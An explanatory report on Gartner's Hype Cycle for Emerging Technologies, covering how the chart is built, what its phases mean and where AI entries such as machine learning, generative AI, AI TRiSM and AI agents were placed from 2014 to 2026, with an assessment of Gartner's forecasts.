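# Artificial intelligence in Gartner's Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies

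## How Gartner builds the Emerging Technologies chart

Gartner is an American research firm that sells technology advice to businesses. Each year it publishes the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, a one-page chart that places a few dozen new technologies along a single curve. The curve rises steeply, falls, then climbs again more gently and levels off. The vertical axis shows what people expect of a technology, and the horizontal axis shows time. This report calls the technologies and practices on the chart "entries", and many of them come from AI. Gartner also publishes a separate Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, here called "the AI chart". The two charts look almost the same but are not always consistent.

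The curve dates from 1995. Jackie Fenn, an analyst who had joined Gartner the year before, noticed that interest in a new technology tended to rise and then fall, and that the technology often dropped out of sight but might start to reappear a year or two later. Fenn's colleague Mark Raskino described this in an Irish Times interview from about 2013, *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Fenn drew the pattern for a one-off report, clients and other analysts liked it, and Gartner made it an annual publication. Gartner (2015) calls the Emerging Technologies chart its longest-running yearly Hype Cycle. Dawson (2021), in *2021 Hype Cycles*, counted more than 90 charts for different fields and industries and described the Emerging Technologies chart as the readers' favourite.

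### The curve and where its shape comes from

Gartner divides the curve into five phases. The table gives Gartner's current definition of each phase, along with the signs of it that two Gartner analysts, Linden and Fenn (2003), listed in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*.

| Phase | What happens | Products and adoption, in the 2003 account |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger (earlier, Technology Trigger) | A breakthrough or public demonstration draws press attention | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing to buy |
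| Peak of Inflated Expectations ("the peak") | Success stories circulate, often alongside many failures; some companies act, many do not | Expensive first-generation products that need heavy customising |
| Trough of Disillusionment ("the trough") | Trials disappoint, interest wanes, suppliers merge or fail | Under 5 per cent of the potential market |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Users learn where the technology works, and more companies pay for pilots | Second- and third-generation products; adoption grows towards 30 per cent |
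| Plateau of Productivity ("the plateau") | Mainstream adoption takes off | About 30 per cent of the target audience has adopted or is adopting |

Gartner has changed the axis labels over the years. Linden and Fenn plotted visibility against maturity. Raskino said that Gartner later decided visibility was only a symptom and relabelled the vertical axis "expectations", by which he meant people's belief in a technology's future value. The horizontal axis became time, but it has no dates. Each edition (the chart for one year) shows many technologies as they look that summer, so readers cannot use it to trace the history of any one of them. They also cannot compare the heights of different technologies. Linden and Fenn noted that every technology has its own scale, and that mesh networking at its peak might still attract less attention than a more famous technology such as video on demand.

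The usual explanation for the dip in the middle of the line is that the line adds two simpler ones together. Raskino described these as a wave of social excitement and the slow spread of actual use. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, give the version most common in the research literature, which they take from a 2010 paper by Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer. In this version, a bell-shaped curve represents hype, which rises as people catch enthusiasm from one another and falls as they lose it. An S-shaped curve represents the technology's maturity, which grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at its natural limits.

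Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, wrote out a sum of this kind. With the constants regrouped for easier reading, it is:

$$H(t) = \frac{4A\,e^{-r(t-t_0)}}{\left(1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}\right)^2} + \frac{B}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0-d)}}$$

Here *H*(*t*) is the height of the curve at time *t*. The first fraction is the bell, which starts near zero, peaks at height *A* at time *t*₀, and falls back to zero. The second is the S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which rises from zero to a final height *B*. The growth rate *r* sets how quickly both curves change, and *d* is the delay between the excitement and the working technology. Nearly all the height comes from the bell early on and from the logistic curve much later. The trough is the period in between, after the excitement has faded but before the technology works.

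The trough therefore depends on the delay. Campani and Vaglio's example sets the heights *A* and *B* to 1 and 0.5, so the sum has a dip only if *r* times *d* exceeds the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. If the delay is shorter, the curve falls from the peak to the plateau without a trough. Their own data on organic light-emitting diodes, which used publications as a proxy for excitement and patents as a proxy for maturity, showed no dip.

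The formula is a rationale for the curve's shape and plays no part in Gartner's published account of how it places technologies. Analysts decide where each technology belongs on a ready-made curve, rather than fitting a bell curve and a logistic curve to each one.

### From 2,000 profiles to a few dozen entries

Each edition starts from a stock of short profiles that Gartner's analysts write, one for each technology the firm follows and for each of what it calls applied frameworks, which are ways of working. A profile defines its subject and has sections on business impact, drivers, obstacles and sample vendors, among others. Raskino put the number of profiles at 1,963, and Gartner (2025) puts it at more than 2,000. The profiles describe kinds of technology rather than particular products. In Raskino's example, Gartner follows mobile commerce but not the iPhone.

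Gartner then leaves out more than 98 per cent of these technologies. Gartner analyst Betsy Burton said in Compare the Cloud's *Gartner's 2015 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* that the 2015 chart features technologies that attract particularly high interest and those that Gartner believes could have a significant impact. For the 2025 edition, Gartner says that it assesses internal and external data and selects for "potential transformational benefits" and broad impact. Interest can be counted, at least roughly, but potential benefit has to be forecast. Gartner's analysts use their judgement to rate it in a companion table called the Priority Matrix.

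The number of technologies on the chart also changes. Gartner (2018) chose 35, and *What is New in the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (Perri, 2022) gives 25 for 2022. For 2025, Gartner (2025) counts 29, while BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025) counts 30, up from 26 the year before. The time horizon has changed too. The 2018 edition covered technologies expected to deliver benefits in five to 10 years, while the 2021 and 2025 editions covered those expected to do so in two to 10. A technology can therefore miss an edition because the chart shrank or the horizon shifted, even if the technology itself hasn't changed.

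Analysts then place each innovation on the curve. Raskino named three kinds of evidence that help them gauge general confidence in an innovation: stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries. Gartner's standard explainer, which appears for instance on the abstract page of the Chinese edition of the AI chart, *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), adds surveys and conversations with technology suppliers and clients. Much of this evidence is measurable, but Linden and Fenn describe the position itself as a "consensus assessment of hype and maturity" by analysts. The position depends mostly on the level of hype on the left of the curve, where little is known about how well a technology works, and more on performance and adoption further right.

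Linden and Fenn give no weights and no rule for turning press clippings and client calls into a point on the curve. Gartner has said what kinds of evidence it uses, so KDnuggets' *More than the Hype* (2017) slightly overstates the secrecy when it calls the placing "a closely guarded secret". But outsiders don't know how Gartner gets from that evidence to a position, so they can't recompute a placement or show that one was wrong on the day Gartner made it. The inputs are partly measured, but Gartner relies on expert judgement to select technologies and position them.

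### Time to plateau

Analysts also estimate how many years each technology will take to reach the last phase, and a symbol on each entry shows this "time to plateau". The magazine Financial Advisor listed the five classes in a piece on the 2017 edition: under two years, two to five, five to 10, more than 10, and "obsolete before plateau".

The end point of the estimate is loosely defined. Gartner currently describes it as the point when mainstream adoption starts to take off and the technology's broad relevance is "clearly paying off", but gives no number. The figure of roughly 30 per cent comes from Linden and Fenn and refers to a share of the technology's target audience, which can be defined in different ways. Thirty per cent of hospitals, for example, is a very different milestone from 30 per cent of all companies. Linden and Fenn also note that the audience may grow or shrink as people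 find out what the technology is good for.

Gartner uses the term "machine customers" for nonhuman economic actors that buy goods or services on behalf of people or organisations, such as a connected car or a smart appliance that places its own orders. The entry appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. BigDATAwire reports that Gartner changed both judgements in 2025, moving the entry slightly forward to a position near the peak and shortening its estimated time to plateau from more than 10 years to between five and 10.

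The new position means that, in Gartner's view, excitement about machine customers had grown and nearly peaked, not that the technology was nearly ready. In Gartner's model, the entry still had to descend into the trough and climb out. The new symbol reflects a separate judgment about adoption, and analysts could have moved the entry along the curve without changing its time to plateau. AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal, often with software tools) were at almost the same point on the 2025 chart, with an estimate of only two to five years. The classes are also wide, so the symbol changes in the same way whether an estimate falls from 11 years to 10 as a year passes or an analyst cuts it from 20 years to six.

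Gartner's estimates of how long a technology takes to move through the cycle vary widely. According to the explainer on its website, an innovation often needs "between three and five years". Raskino said anywhere from 10 to 30, and gave the example of customer relationship management software, which appeared in the 1980s and left the cycle around 2005. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for "fast-track" technologies such as text messaging, five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for "long-fuse" ones. They put artificial intelligence in the last group, citing a science-fiction-style fascination that ran far ahead of its real capabilities.

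Some of the gap may come from when one starts counting, since a technology can exist for years before Gartner puts it on a chart. For the Emerging Technologies chart, though, the short figure is hard to defend, and Raskino's range fits the chart's symbols much better. The short figure appears on the abstract page of Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024), the same edition in which machine customers had more than 10 years to go. Perri also wrote that many of the 2022 entries would take 10 years or more.

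Raskino also said that only about 40 per cent of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau, and that the rest get stuck along the way. This conflicts with the Japanese abstract of Gartner's methodology document, *Gartnerのハイプ・サイクルを理解する* (Horiuchi, 2024), which still says that most innovations pass through the full pattern. Outside studies also dispute that claim. If Raskino's figure is about right, a time to plateau is best read as an estimate of when a technology will reach the plateau, provided that it does.

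### Separate charts, and entries that disappear

The Emerging Technologies chart draws on every field Gartner covers, so AI technologies compete for places with others such as programmable money and humanoid robots. Gartner favours young technologies that might change many industries at once. Dawson describes the separate AI chart as a guide for data and analytics leaders to AI innovations "in various phases of maturation, adoption and hype", so it can include narrower techniques and ones that are no longer new. Gartner has since added a chart for agentic AI (AI agents), as its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* explains.

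One profile can appear on several charts, and its position can differ between them. Linden and Fenn defend this with the example of speech recognition, which in 2003 was climbing the slope in call centres but was in the trough on office desktops. The practice is reasonable, but it makes references to "the Gartner Hype Cycle" ambiguous unless they name the chart. In August 2025 Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the peak of the AI chart. Five weeks later, in BigDATAwire's reading, they were just short of the peak on the Emerging Technologies chart.

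The difference was much larger for AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management), Gartner's name for the practices and tools that keep AI systems reliable, secure and within policy. According to the news site IT-Online, it was one of two innovations that dominated the peak of the AI chart that August. In September it was missing from the Emerging Technologies chart, although it had appeared there the year before. Its absence plainly did not mean that interest had collapsed in a month, or that the technology had matured, since it had just been at the peak of the AI chart.

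Gartner rotates the entries on the chart. Shein (2022), in *Gartner identifies 25 emerging technologies in its 2022 hype cycle*, quotes the firm as saying that it features topics "for a year or two" and then removes them to make room for others. Many removed technologies remain on other charts. Gartner retires some profiles and updates others. A new name can also replace an old one. BigDATAwire reports that AI agents replaced two 2024 entries, autonomous agents and multiagent systems. Some technologies do fail, and Linden and Fenn describe technologies that a competitor made obsolete or that were absorbed into other products until nobody treated them as a category. A technology's absence from the next edition doesn't show which of these things happened.

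Rotation also limits what the chart can record. Even if a technology travels the curve in three to five years, as Gartner states on its website, an entry removed after one or two years will have covered only part of it. Most AI entries therefore appear on the Emerging Technologies chart on the way up or near the top, and information about what happened to them afterwards has to come from other charts or from sources outside Gartner.

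## Machine learning, cognitive computing, deep learning and generative AI at the peak

AI was on the chart from the first edition in 1995, which had entries for intelligent agents and emergent computation. Intelligent agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In emergent computation, complex behaviour arises from many simple parts, as in a neural network. Entries for AI's leading method, or for something close to the whole field, came much later: machine learning in 2015, cognitive computing and deep learning in 2017, and generative AI in 2020.

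### Machine learning, cognitive computing and deep learning, 2014 to 2019

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and Gartner has also listed it as "deep neural nets". Cognitive computing is a vaguer term, closer to a sales label than a method, for systems that do tasks people associate with thinking. Gartner's examples of "cognitive systems" in 2015 were software that suggests how to structure an email reply, writes text or answers customers' questions.

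Gartner's releases give positions for only a few entries, so the table combines them with what journalists read off the chart.

| Edition | Machine learning | Cognitive computing | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2015 | Past the peak | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2016 | At the peak | Not listed, but "cognitive expert advisors" appears | Not listed |
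| 2017 | At the peak | Just crossing the peak | Just crossing the peak |
| 2018 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed as deep neural nets, two to five years from mainstream adoption |
| 2019 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Gartner (2014) named 44 technologies in its release on the 2014 edition, but none of these three. It listed AI by product instead, as smart advisors, smart robots, virtual personal assistants, autonomous vehicles and natural-language question answering. Gartner also launched a separate chart for "smart machines" that year.

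KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle* (2015) noted that machine learning first appeared on the chart that year, already past the peak. It replaced big data, which had been entering the trough in 2014 and was no longer on the chart. Gartner's analysts evidently judged that the excitement about machine learning had built up before they added it.

A year later, Bushell-Embling (2016) reported in *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* that machine learning had reached the peak of the 2016 edition. In Gartner's model, an entry that has passed the peak should move down towards the trough, so either the analysts moved machine learning back up, or it barely moved and two journalists described a dot near the top of the curve differently. Gartner (2016) doesn't settle the matter, because it listed machine learning under the theme "the perceptual smart machine age" without giving its position.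 The same edition introduced the word "cognitive". According to BigDATAwire's *‘Smart Machines’ Top the Hype Cycle, Gartner Says* (2016), cognitive expert advisers replaced the smart advisors of earlier years.

Gartner (2017) wrote in its release that "deep learning, autonomous learning and cognitive computing are just crossing the peak". This is a little puzzling, because "autonomous learning" is not in the release's list of AI technologies. Machine learning is in the list, but the release doesn't give its position. CIOL's *AI everywhere technologies are moving rapidly through Gartner's Hype Cycle* put both machine learning and deep learning at the peak. CIOL read the curve loosely, placing blockchain in the trough when Gartner said only that it had passed the peak, but the two accounts roughly agree on deep learning.

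Machine learning, deep learning and cognitive computing all reached the peak. Gartner said that deep learning and cognitive computing were there in 2017, though already starting to move past it. The evidence for machine learning comes from journalists' readings of the 2016 and 2017 charts.

Gartner's release on the 2018 edition names 34 of its 35 entries, counting two levels of autonomous driving separately, and neither machine learning nor cognitive computing is among them. Deep learning stayed for one more year, listed as deep neural nets. Gartner expected it to reach mainstream adoption in "the next two to five years", or between August 2020 and August 2023, but the release does not give its position on the curve.

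In 2019 Gartner rebuilt the chart around technologies it had not featured before and removed most of the 2018 entries, including deep neural nets. It said that this "does not mean that those technologies have ceased to be important" (Gartner, 2019). Deep learning no longer appeared by name, but several of the new entries were narrower forms of it. One was transfer learning, which reuses a model trained on one task for another. Another was generative adversarial networks, which pair a neural network that produces images or other data with a second that tries to tell them from real ones.

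None of the three ever reached the trough or the plateau on the Emerging Technologies chart, and other Gartner charts cannot simply be used to fill in those later stages. In September 2018, Gartner (2018) placed machine learning close to the peak on its chart for information and communication technology in India, up from the Innovation Trigger in 2017, with two to five years to mainstream adoption. The Emerging Technologies chart published a month earlier did not include machine learning.

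Gartner made one forecast for these technologies that an outsider could check. In December 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that "smart machines", an umbrella term for technologies including cognitive computing, machine learning and deep learning, would enter mainstream adoption by 2021, "with 30 percent adoption by large companies". The forecast includes a date, a threshold and a population, and no symbol on the chart has all three. But by 2021 the three entries had been missing from the chart for at least two editions, so it could not show the result.

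### Generative AI, 2020 to 2026

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or other content. It appears on several Gartner charts, and most of the confusion about its placement comes from mixing up those charts.

| Date | Chart | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Emerging Technologies | Innovation Trigger |
| 2021 | Emerging Technologies | Listed |
| 2022 | Emerging Technologies | Not listed, but foundation models appears |
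| August 2023 | Emerging Technologies | At the peak, two to five years |
| August 2024 | Emerging Technologies | Past the peak |
| July 2025 | Procurement and sourcing | Trough, for generative AI in procurement |
| August 2025 | AI chart | Trough |
| September 2025 | Emerging Technologies | Not listed, but domain-specific generative AI models appears |
| May 2026 | Generative AI | None of 30 separate technologies on the plateau |

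Generative AI appears to have been in the Innovation Trigger in 2020. *AI dominates Gartner's latest Hype Cycle for emerging technologies* (2020), a post on a technology blog, counted nine AI entries among the 30 on that year's edition. It put four of them at the peak (responsible AI, AI-augmented development, embedded AI and explainable AI) and "most" of the nine in the Innovation Trigger. Most of nine is at least five, so the other five entries, including generative AI, must all have been in the Innovation Trigger. This placement is inferred from a weak secondhand source, though nothing contradicts it.

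There is even less evidence for the next edition. BigDATAwire wrote in 2025 that Gartner had included generative AI in its "2020 and 2020" charts before dropping it from the 2022 version. The second 2020 is almost certainly a misprint for 2021.

The "whoops" is there because OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, about three months after Gartner published the edition without generative AI. The omission looks like a terrible prediction of where attention was about to go, but Gartner had not overlooked the underlying technology. The 2022 edition included foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and ChatGPT runs on a model of this kind. The removal also fits Gartner's habit of dropping entries after a year or two, since generative AI had already been listed for two years.

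Generative AI returned to the Hype Cycle in 2023 at the peak, a placement Gartner (2023) announced in the headline of its August release. Arun Chandrasekaran, the Gartner analyst quoted there, pointed to the scale of foundation models, the viral adoption of conversational agents and the spread of generative applications. In three years, generative AI had gone from an early position on the chart to absence to the peak, rising fastest between two editions.

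In August 2024 Gartner (2024) described generative AI as "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". Chandrasekaran attributed this to businesses shifting from excitement about foundation models to uses that would earn a return. This was the furthest generative AI got on the Emerging Technologies chart, so it never reached the trough there.

The reports that generative AI fell into the trough in 2025 are accurate, but they concern charts other than the one for emerging technologies. In July, Gartner (2025) said that generative AI for procurement had entered the trough on its chart for procurement and sourcing. In August, BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI as a whole was in the trough on Gartner's AI chart. *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a talk by a Gartner analyst, also discusses generative AI in the trough on the AI chart, and attributes the speed of movement there partly to the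 amount of investment.

BigDATAwire gives some of the reasons. Only 43 per cent of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI, and fewer than half had formal policies to track access, usage or accountability. These problems are mostly within the organisations adopting AI, and they can stall a project even if the model works well, which is roughly what Gartner means by the trough.

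A month later, generative AI and prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions for generative models, were missing from the 2025 Emerging Technologies chart. Domain-specific generative AI models, a narrower entry, were new. In its release on that edition, Gartner highlighted machine customers, AI agents, decision intelligence and programmable money. It mentioned generative AI only in passing, as one source of the hype that had exposed weaknesses in how companies make decisions. In its August release on the AI chart, Gartner had already described a "gradual pivot" away from generative AI as the central focus.

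Gartner recorded its webinar *The Gartner 2026 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* in September 2025, and despite its title, it covers the 2025 edition. Gartner's public page for the chart still showed the 2025 edition in August 2026. The last documented position of generative AI on the Emerging Technologies chart is therefore from 2024.

### Scoring the 2023 forecast

In August 2023, Gartner projected that generative AI would "reach transformational benefit within two to five years", or between August 2025 and August 2028, counting from the release. As of early December 2026, about 20 months of that period remain, so the forecast cannot have failed yet. Whether it has already come true depends on how "transformational benefit" is measured.

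"Transformational benefit" is a poor criterion because somebody who thinks generative AI has transformed programming could say it has already been met, while somebody looking for a visible jump in national productivity might wait for years. The chart's symbol refers to the plateau, which is easier to test. Gartner's latest description of the plateau, on the abstract page of its *2026年中国数据、分析和人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a chart of data and AI technologies in China, is that more users see real-world benefits and the innovation "goes mainstream".

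Gartner's older guide put the start of the plateau at about 30 per cent of the target audience, and its December 2016 forecast used the same share of large companies. By comparison, a 2026 Gartner survey found that only 22 per cent of organisations had successfully scaled AI across multiple business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. About 11 per cent did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025.

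The survey's 22 per cent and the forecast's 30 per cent measure different things. The survey asked about AI of every kind and counted only organisations that had scaled it across several units, which is a stricter test than adoption. If respondents counted generative AI as AI, as nearly all surely did, then at most 22 per cent had scaled generative AI in this way. The share using AI of any kind is at least 22 per cent, and only eight more points would be needed to reach 30. Ordinary use of generative AI among large companies has therefore likely passed the old threshold already, though a survey that asked about it by name would be much better evidence.

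Official statistics on business use could differ from this answer without contradicting it, because a government survey that counts each firm once gives a five-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. The national share could stay under 30 per cent long after most large companies had adopted the technology. Gartner's clients are mainly organisations big enough to buy research, so large companies are the fairer test of its forecast, but Gartner did not specify in 2023 which companies the forecast covered.

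The evidence on benefits is less favourable. On its page about the 2025 edition, Gartner reported that only 25 per cent of workers said they had used generative AI tools to significantly reduce the effort of a critical task. This figure is useful because it concerns the results of generative AI specifically, but it is over a year old and the field changes quickly. More recently, Gartner (2026) wrote in an October article on the 2026 AI chart that investment remained strong while "value realization remains uneven". Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) forecasts that through 2028 at least half of generative AI projects will overrun their budgets because of poor architectural choices and a lack of operational know-how. A project can overrun and still pay for itself, but this forecast sits awkwardly with the prediction that the technology will be clearly paying off by August 2028.

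Sales at the companies that develop generative AI models, by contrast, have grown steeply, which is hard to reconcile with customers having tried the technology and been disappointed. Yet revenue does not show how many organisations have adopted generative AI, because a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. It also measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain. The developers' own profits are not relevant here, because the plateau concerns whether the technology is worth its cost to users, and a supplier can lose money on a product that serves its buyers well.

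By the remaining measure, Gartner's own placements, the forecast is still far from being met. In August 2025, just as the forecast window opened, generative AI was in the trough of the AI chart. It would have to move through the whole slope in three years to be on the plateau by August 2028. That would be consistent with Gartner's public figure of three to five years for the full cycle, but exceptional by Raskino's range of 10 to 30 years.

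In the 2026 edition of its separate chart for generative AI, Gartner assessed 30 technologies and found none on the plateau, according to an account in The Register relayed by Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today. Gartner also expected most companies building their own customised models to give up because of cost, complexity and technical debt. This is limited evidence against the 2023 forecast, which was about the field as a whole. The chart's entries are individual techniques and tools, and a field can be in everyday use while its components keep changing.

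As of December 2026, generative AI has probably met the adoption half of Gartner's definition among large companies, but nobody has shown that it has met the benefit half, so the forecast is still open. A fair test in August 2028 would be to ask a defined group of large companies whether they use generative AI routinely and whether it has returned more than it cost. If at least 30 per cent could answer yes to both, Gartner's forecast was right. Pilot projects, one-off chatbot trials and suppliers' sales figures would not count. The Emerging Technologies chart will not show whether the forecast was right unless Gartner puts generative AI back on it.

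## Causal AI, AI simulation, AI TRiSM, AI agents and artificial general intelligence

Gartner groups each edition's entries into a few themes. In 2023 it put generative AI in a theme called "emergent AI", along with causal AI, AI simulation and four other techniques, including reinforcement learning and federated machine learning. Gartner expected these techniques to improve digital customer experiences and business decisions. AI TRiSM appeared in the same edition, but under the theme "human-centric security and privacy".

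Gartner changed the AI theme from "emergent AI" in 2023 to "autonomous AI" in 2024, and in 2025 it divided most of the AI entries between "autonomous business" and "hypermachinity". Gartner groups entries by what it wants to say about them that year, so an entry can change theme while the technology stays the same. For example, federated machine learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place, moved from emergent AI in 2023 to the security theme in 2024.

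| Entry | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal AI | Listed, two to five years | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI simulation | Listed | Not listed | Not listed, but "intelligent simulation" appears |
| AI TRiSM | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Autonomous agents and multiagent systems | Not listed | Both listed | Not listed |
| AI agents | Not listed | Not listed | Just short of the peak, two to five years |
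| Artificial general intelligence | Not listed | Listed, more than 10 years | Listed further back on the curve, more than 10 years |

The years in the table are times to plateau. Gartner's releases list AI simulation, AI TRiSM and the two agent entries of 2024 but do not give a position or time to plateau for any of them. No 2026 edition appears to have been public by early December 2026, so information about these entries in 2026 has to come from Gartner's other charts.

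### Causal AI and AI simulation

Gartner uses the term "causal AI" for systems that identify cause-and-effect relationships and use them to recommend actions. Most machine learning finds correlations instead. Correlations are often enough for prediction, but they can mislead a company that wants to know the effect of a change.

Suppose a software company has 1,000 customers, half large and half small. Its staff gave training calls to 500 of them, mostly large customers, who tend to renew their contracts anyway. Of the customers who got a call, 82 per cent renewed, against 58 per cent of the others. A model that has learned only this correlation would predict that calling the other 500 would raise their renewal rate by the full 24 percentage points, or 120 extra contracts.

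| Customers | Renewed after a call | Renewed without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Small | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All | 410 of 500 (82%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

Among customers of the same size, the call made no difference. A causal model would estimate the renewal rate if the company called everybody, by weighting the rate for each size by that size's share of all customers:

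$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

The same calculation for calling nobody also gives 70 per cent, so the company would pay for 500 extra calls and gain no contracts from them.

Correcting for customer size is easy once somebody knows that it matters. But if the staff had also favoured customers who sounded keen, and nobody had written that down, the correction would still leave a false effect. The company can't detect this from the renewal data alone. It needs either people who know how the staff chose customers or an experiment that picks customers at random.

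Causal AI appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 editions. In *Generative AI has reached the Peak of Inflated Expectations*, the technology news site Neowin read the 2023 chart as putting causal AI two to five years from the plateau, the same as generative AI. Neowin described the placement of generative AI as "more of a fuzzy estimate". Two to five years looks optimistic for causal AI, which needs so much knowledge of each business, when anybody can try generative AI by typing a question. The forecast may also be hard to check, because a company can use causal methods in its pricing or marketing software without calling them causal AI.

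AI simulation combines AI with simulated environments so that each can improve the other. A warehouse operator could train the software that steers its robots in a virtual warehouse, where blocked aisles and collisions do no harm. It could also use AI to speed up the simulation, for example by using a model to approximate slow physics calculations. The main risk is that the virtual warehouse differs from the real one. If its floor is always dry, the robots may never learn to slow down on a wet one.

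Causal AI and AI simulation were not on the 2024 edition, though Gartner did not announce their removal. Gartner's release gives a total of 25 technologies, naming 22 in its lists of themes and discussing generative AI separately. The other two, according to BigDATAwire, were AI supercomputing and artificial general intelligence.

Gartner still included causal AI and AI simulation on its AI chart of June 2025, one of three charts reproduced in a Chinese-language booklet it published in 2026. The booklet also names all 30 entries on the 2025 Emerging Technologies chart. Causal AI is not among them, but "intelligent simulation" is. This may be AI simulation under a new name or a broader idea that includes it. Either way, simulation returned to that chart after a one-year gap.

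Gartner expects that by 2030, half of the companies that use intelligent simulation will each gain more than $1 billion in savings or new revenue from it. Only very large companies could gain that much from one technique, so the forecast makes sense only if they make up most of the users. The forecast also doesn't specify how many companies will use intelligent simulation, so it could come true with just a handful of them.

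### AI TRiSM and the problem of placing a practice

AI TRiSM involves practices an organisation must carry out as well as products it can buy. For example, a bank that uses one AI model to assess loans and another to answer customers' questions would need to know about both, and about any others its departments had started using on their own. It would have to test each model before launch, limit the data the model can access, check its outputs after launch and stop it when it breaks the bank's rules. The bank would also need rules for its employees, who might otherwise paste customers' records into an outside chatbot.

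That last risk helps explain why Gartner put AI TRiSM under a security theme rather than emergent AI. In 2023 Gartner called people "the chief cause of security incidents and data breaches". A year later Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran added that employees often put getting business done ahead of security when they must choose between them.

Gartner (2026) described two parts of this work in an article on the 2026 AI chart. AI observability tools monitor running systems for silent failures and for answers that are plausible but wrong. AI governance tools use those signals to enforce policy. If the bank's chatbot began to quote an interest rate that the bank didn't offer, the observability tool should detect the error and the governance tool should stop it.

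Gartner applies the Hype Cycle to ways of working, such as AI TRiSM, as well as to technologies. Excitement about a way of working can rise and fall, as it does with management fashions. Suppliers also sell AI TRiSM tools, which, like other software, can disappoint their first buyers and improve in later versions.

The later phases fit less well, because Gartner defines both the trough and the plateau by the returns that users see. The benefit of a safeguard is mostly accidents that don't happen, which are hard to count. If the bank's chatbot never leaks a customer's records, the bank cannot easily tell whether its controls prevented a leak or none would have happened anyway. The practice could also become mainstream without any enthusiasm for it if a regulator made it compulsory.

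It is also unclear what counts as adoption. A bank could be counted as an adopter in a survey even if it ignores its monitoring tool's alerts or doesn't enforce its AI policy. The parts of AI TRiSM may also mature at different speeds, although a single dot represents them all. Gartner's 2026 agentic AI chart has separate entries for similar practices, namely the governance, security and cost control of agents, and Gartner says these are spread across the curve.

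AI TRiSM's position on the Hype Cycle is reasonable evidence of how much attention it is getting, but weak evidence of how well organisations do it. Comparing the number of incidents at similar organisations with and without these controls would be better evidence of whether it works.

### Agents, and how many organisations use them

Two entries in the 2024 Hype Cycle covered AI agents. An autonomous agent pursues a goal with little human direction, for example by rebooking a cancelled business trip. A multiagent system divides such a job among several agents, so that one searches for flights, another checks the company's travel policy and a third pays. Gartner put both under autonomous AI. Chandrasekaran said that the AI models of the time "lack agency" and that the change would be gradual, although research labs were quickly releasing agents.

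A year later Gartner replaced both entries with one, AI agents, which it defined as systems that can perceive, make decisions, take actions and achieve goals in digital or physical environments. The new entry was just short of the peak, and Gartner expected it to reach the plateau in two to five years. It belonged to the autonomous business theme, in which software buys, sells and makes decisions for companies. Gartner reported that 29 per cent of chief executives were already working on a strategy for machine customers and AI agents.

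In the same release, Gartner warned that trust in agents "remains limited" because people doubted whether agents could predict and carry out tasks accurately. It added that an agent without human oversight could make important decisions before anyone noticed. A mistake by an agent with access to payments can do more damage than one by a chatbot that only writes text, because the agent can send money before anyone checks its output.

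Gartner's 2026 adoption figures come from a survey of technology executives, published with its separate agentic AI chart. Only 17 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents, but another 42 per cent planned to do so within 12 months and a further 22 per cent in the year after that. If they all did so, 81 per cent would have agents within two years. Gartner called this the most aggressive adoption curve of any emerging technology in the survey.

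Companies evidently made plans to use agents despite limited trust in them. That limited trust may be one reason why only 17 per cent had deployed agents, but cost, old software or a lack of skilled staff could also explain the figure. Most deployed agents did narrow jobs, and Gartner judged that fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses.

The figures make the estimate of two to five years look achievable, at least for adoption. Counted from September 2025, that means between September 2027 and September 2030. The older guide's threshold of about 30 per cent is 13 percentage points above 17 per cent. To reach it, fewer than a third of the organisations that planned to deploy agents within a year would need to carry out their plans.

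Gartner also forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. In its notes on the 2025 AI chart, it predicted that over 70 per cent of these projects would fail by 2029. These forecasts are compatible with rapid adoption because the survey counts organisations rather than projects, so a company that abandons three agents and keeps a fourth has still deployed one. The forecasts are harder to reconcile with the other half of the plateau's definition, which requires the technology to be producing clear benefits.

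The 17 per cent figure is uncertain. Gartner blames many of the expected failures on "agent washing", in which suppliers relabel older automation tools as agents. Managers who have bought such tools may report in surveys that their organisations use agents, which would make the figure too high. The figure is probably also out of date. The agentic AI chart is dated April 2026, and Gartner was still giving the same figure for "today" in October. If even a modest share of the planned deployments had gone ahead by then, the true figure was well above 17 per cent.

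### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the only technology here that nobody had built when Gartner listed it. In 2024 Gartner described AI systems "that can perform any task a human can perform" as beginning to move slowly from science fiction to reality. Such a system could keep a company's accounts, negotiate its lease and then learn a new job as a good employee would, without developers building a separate product for each task.

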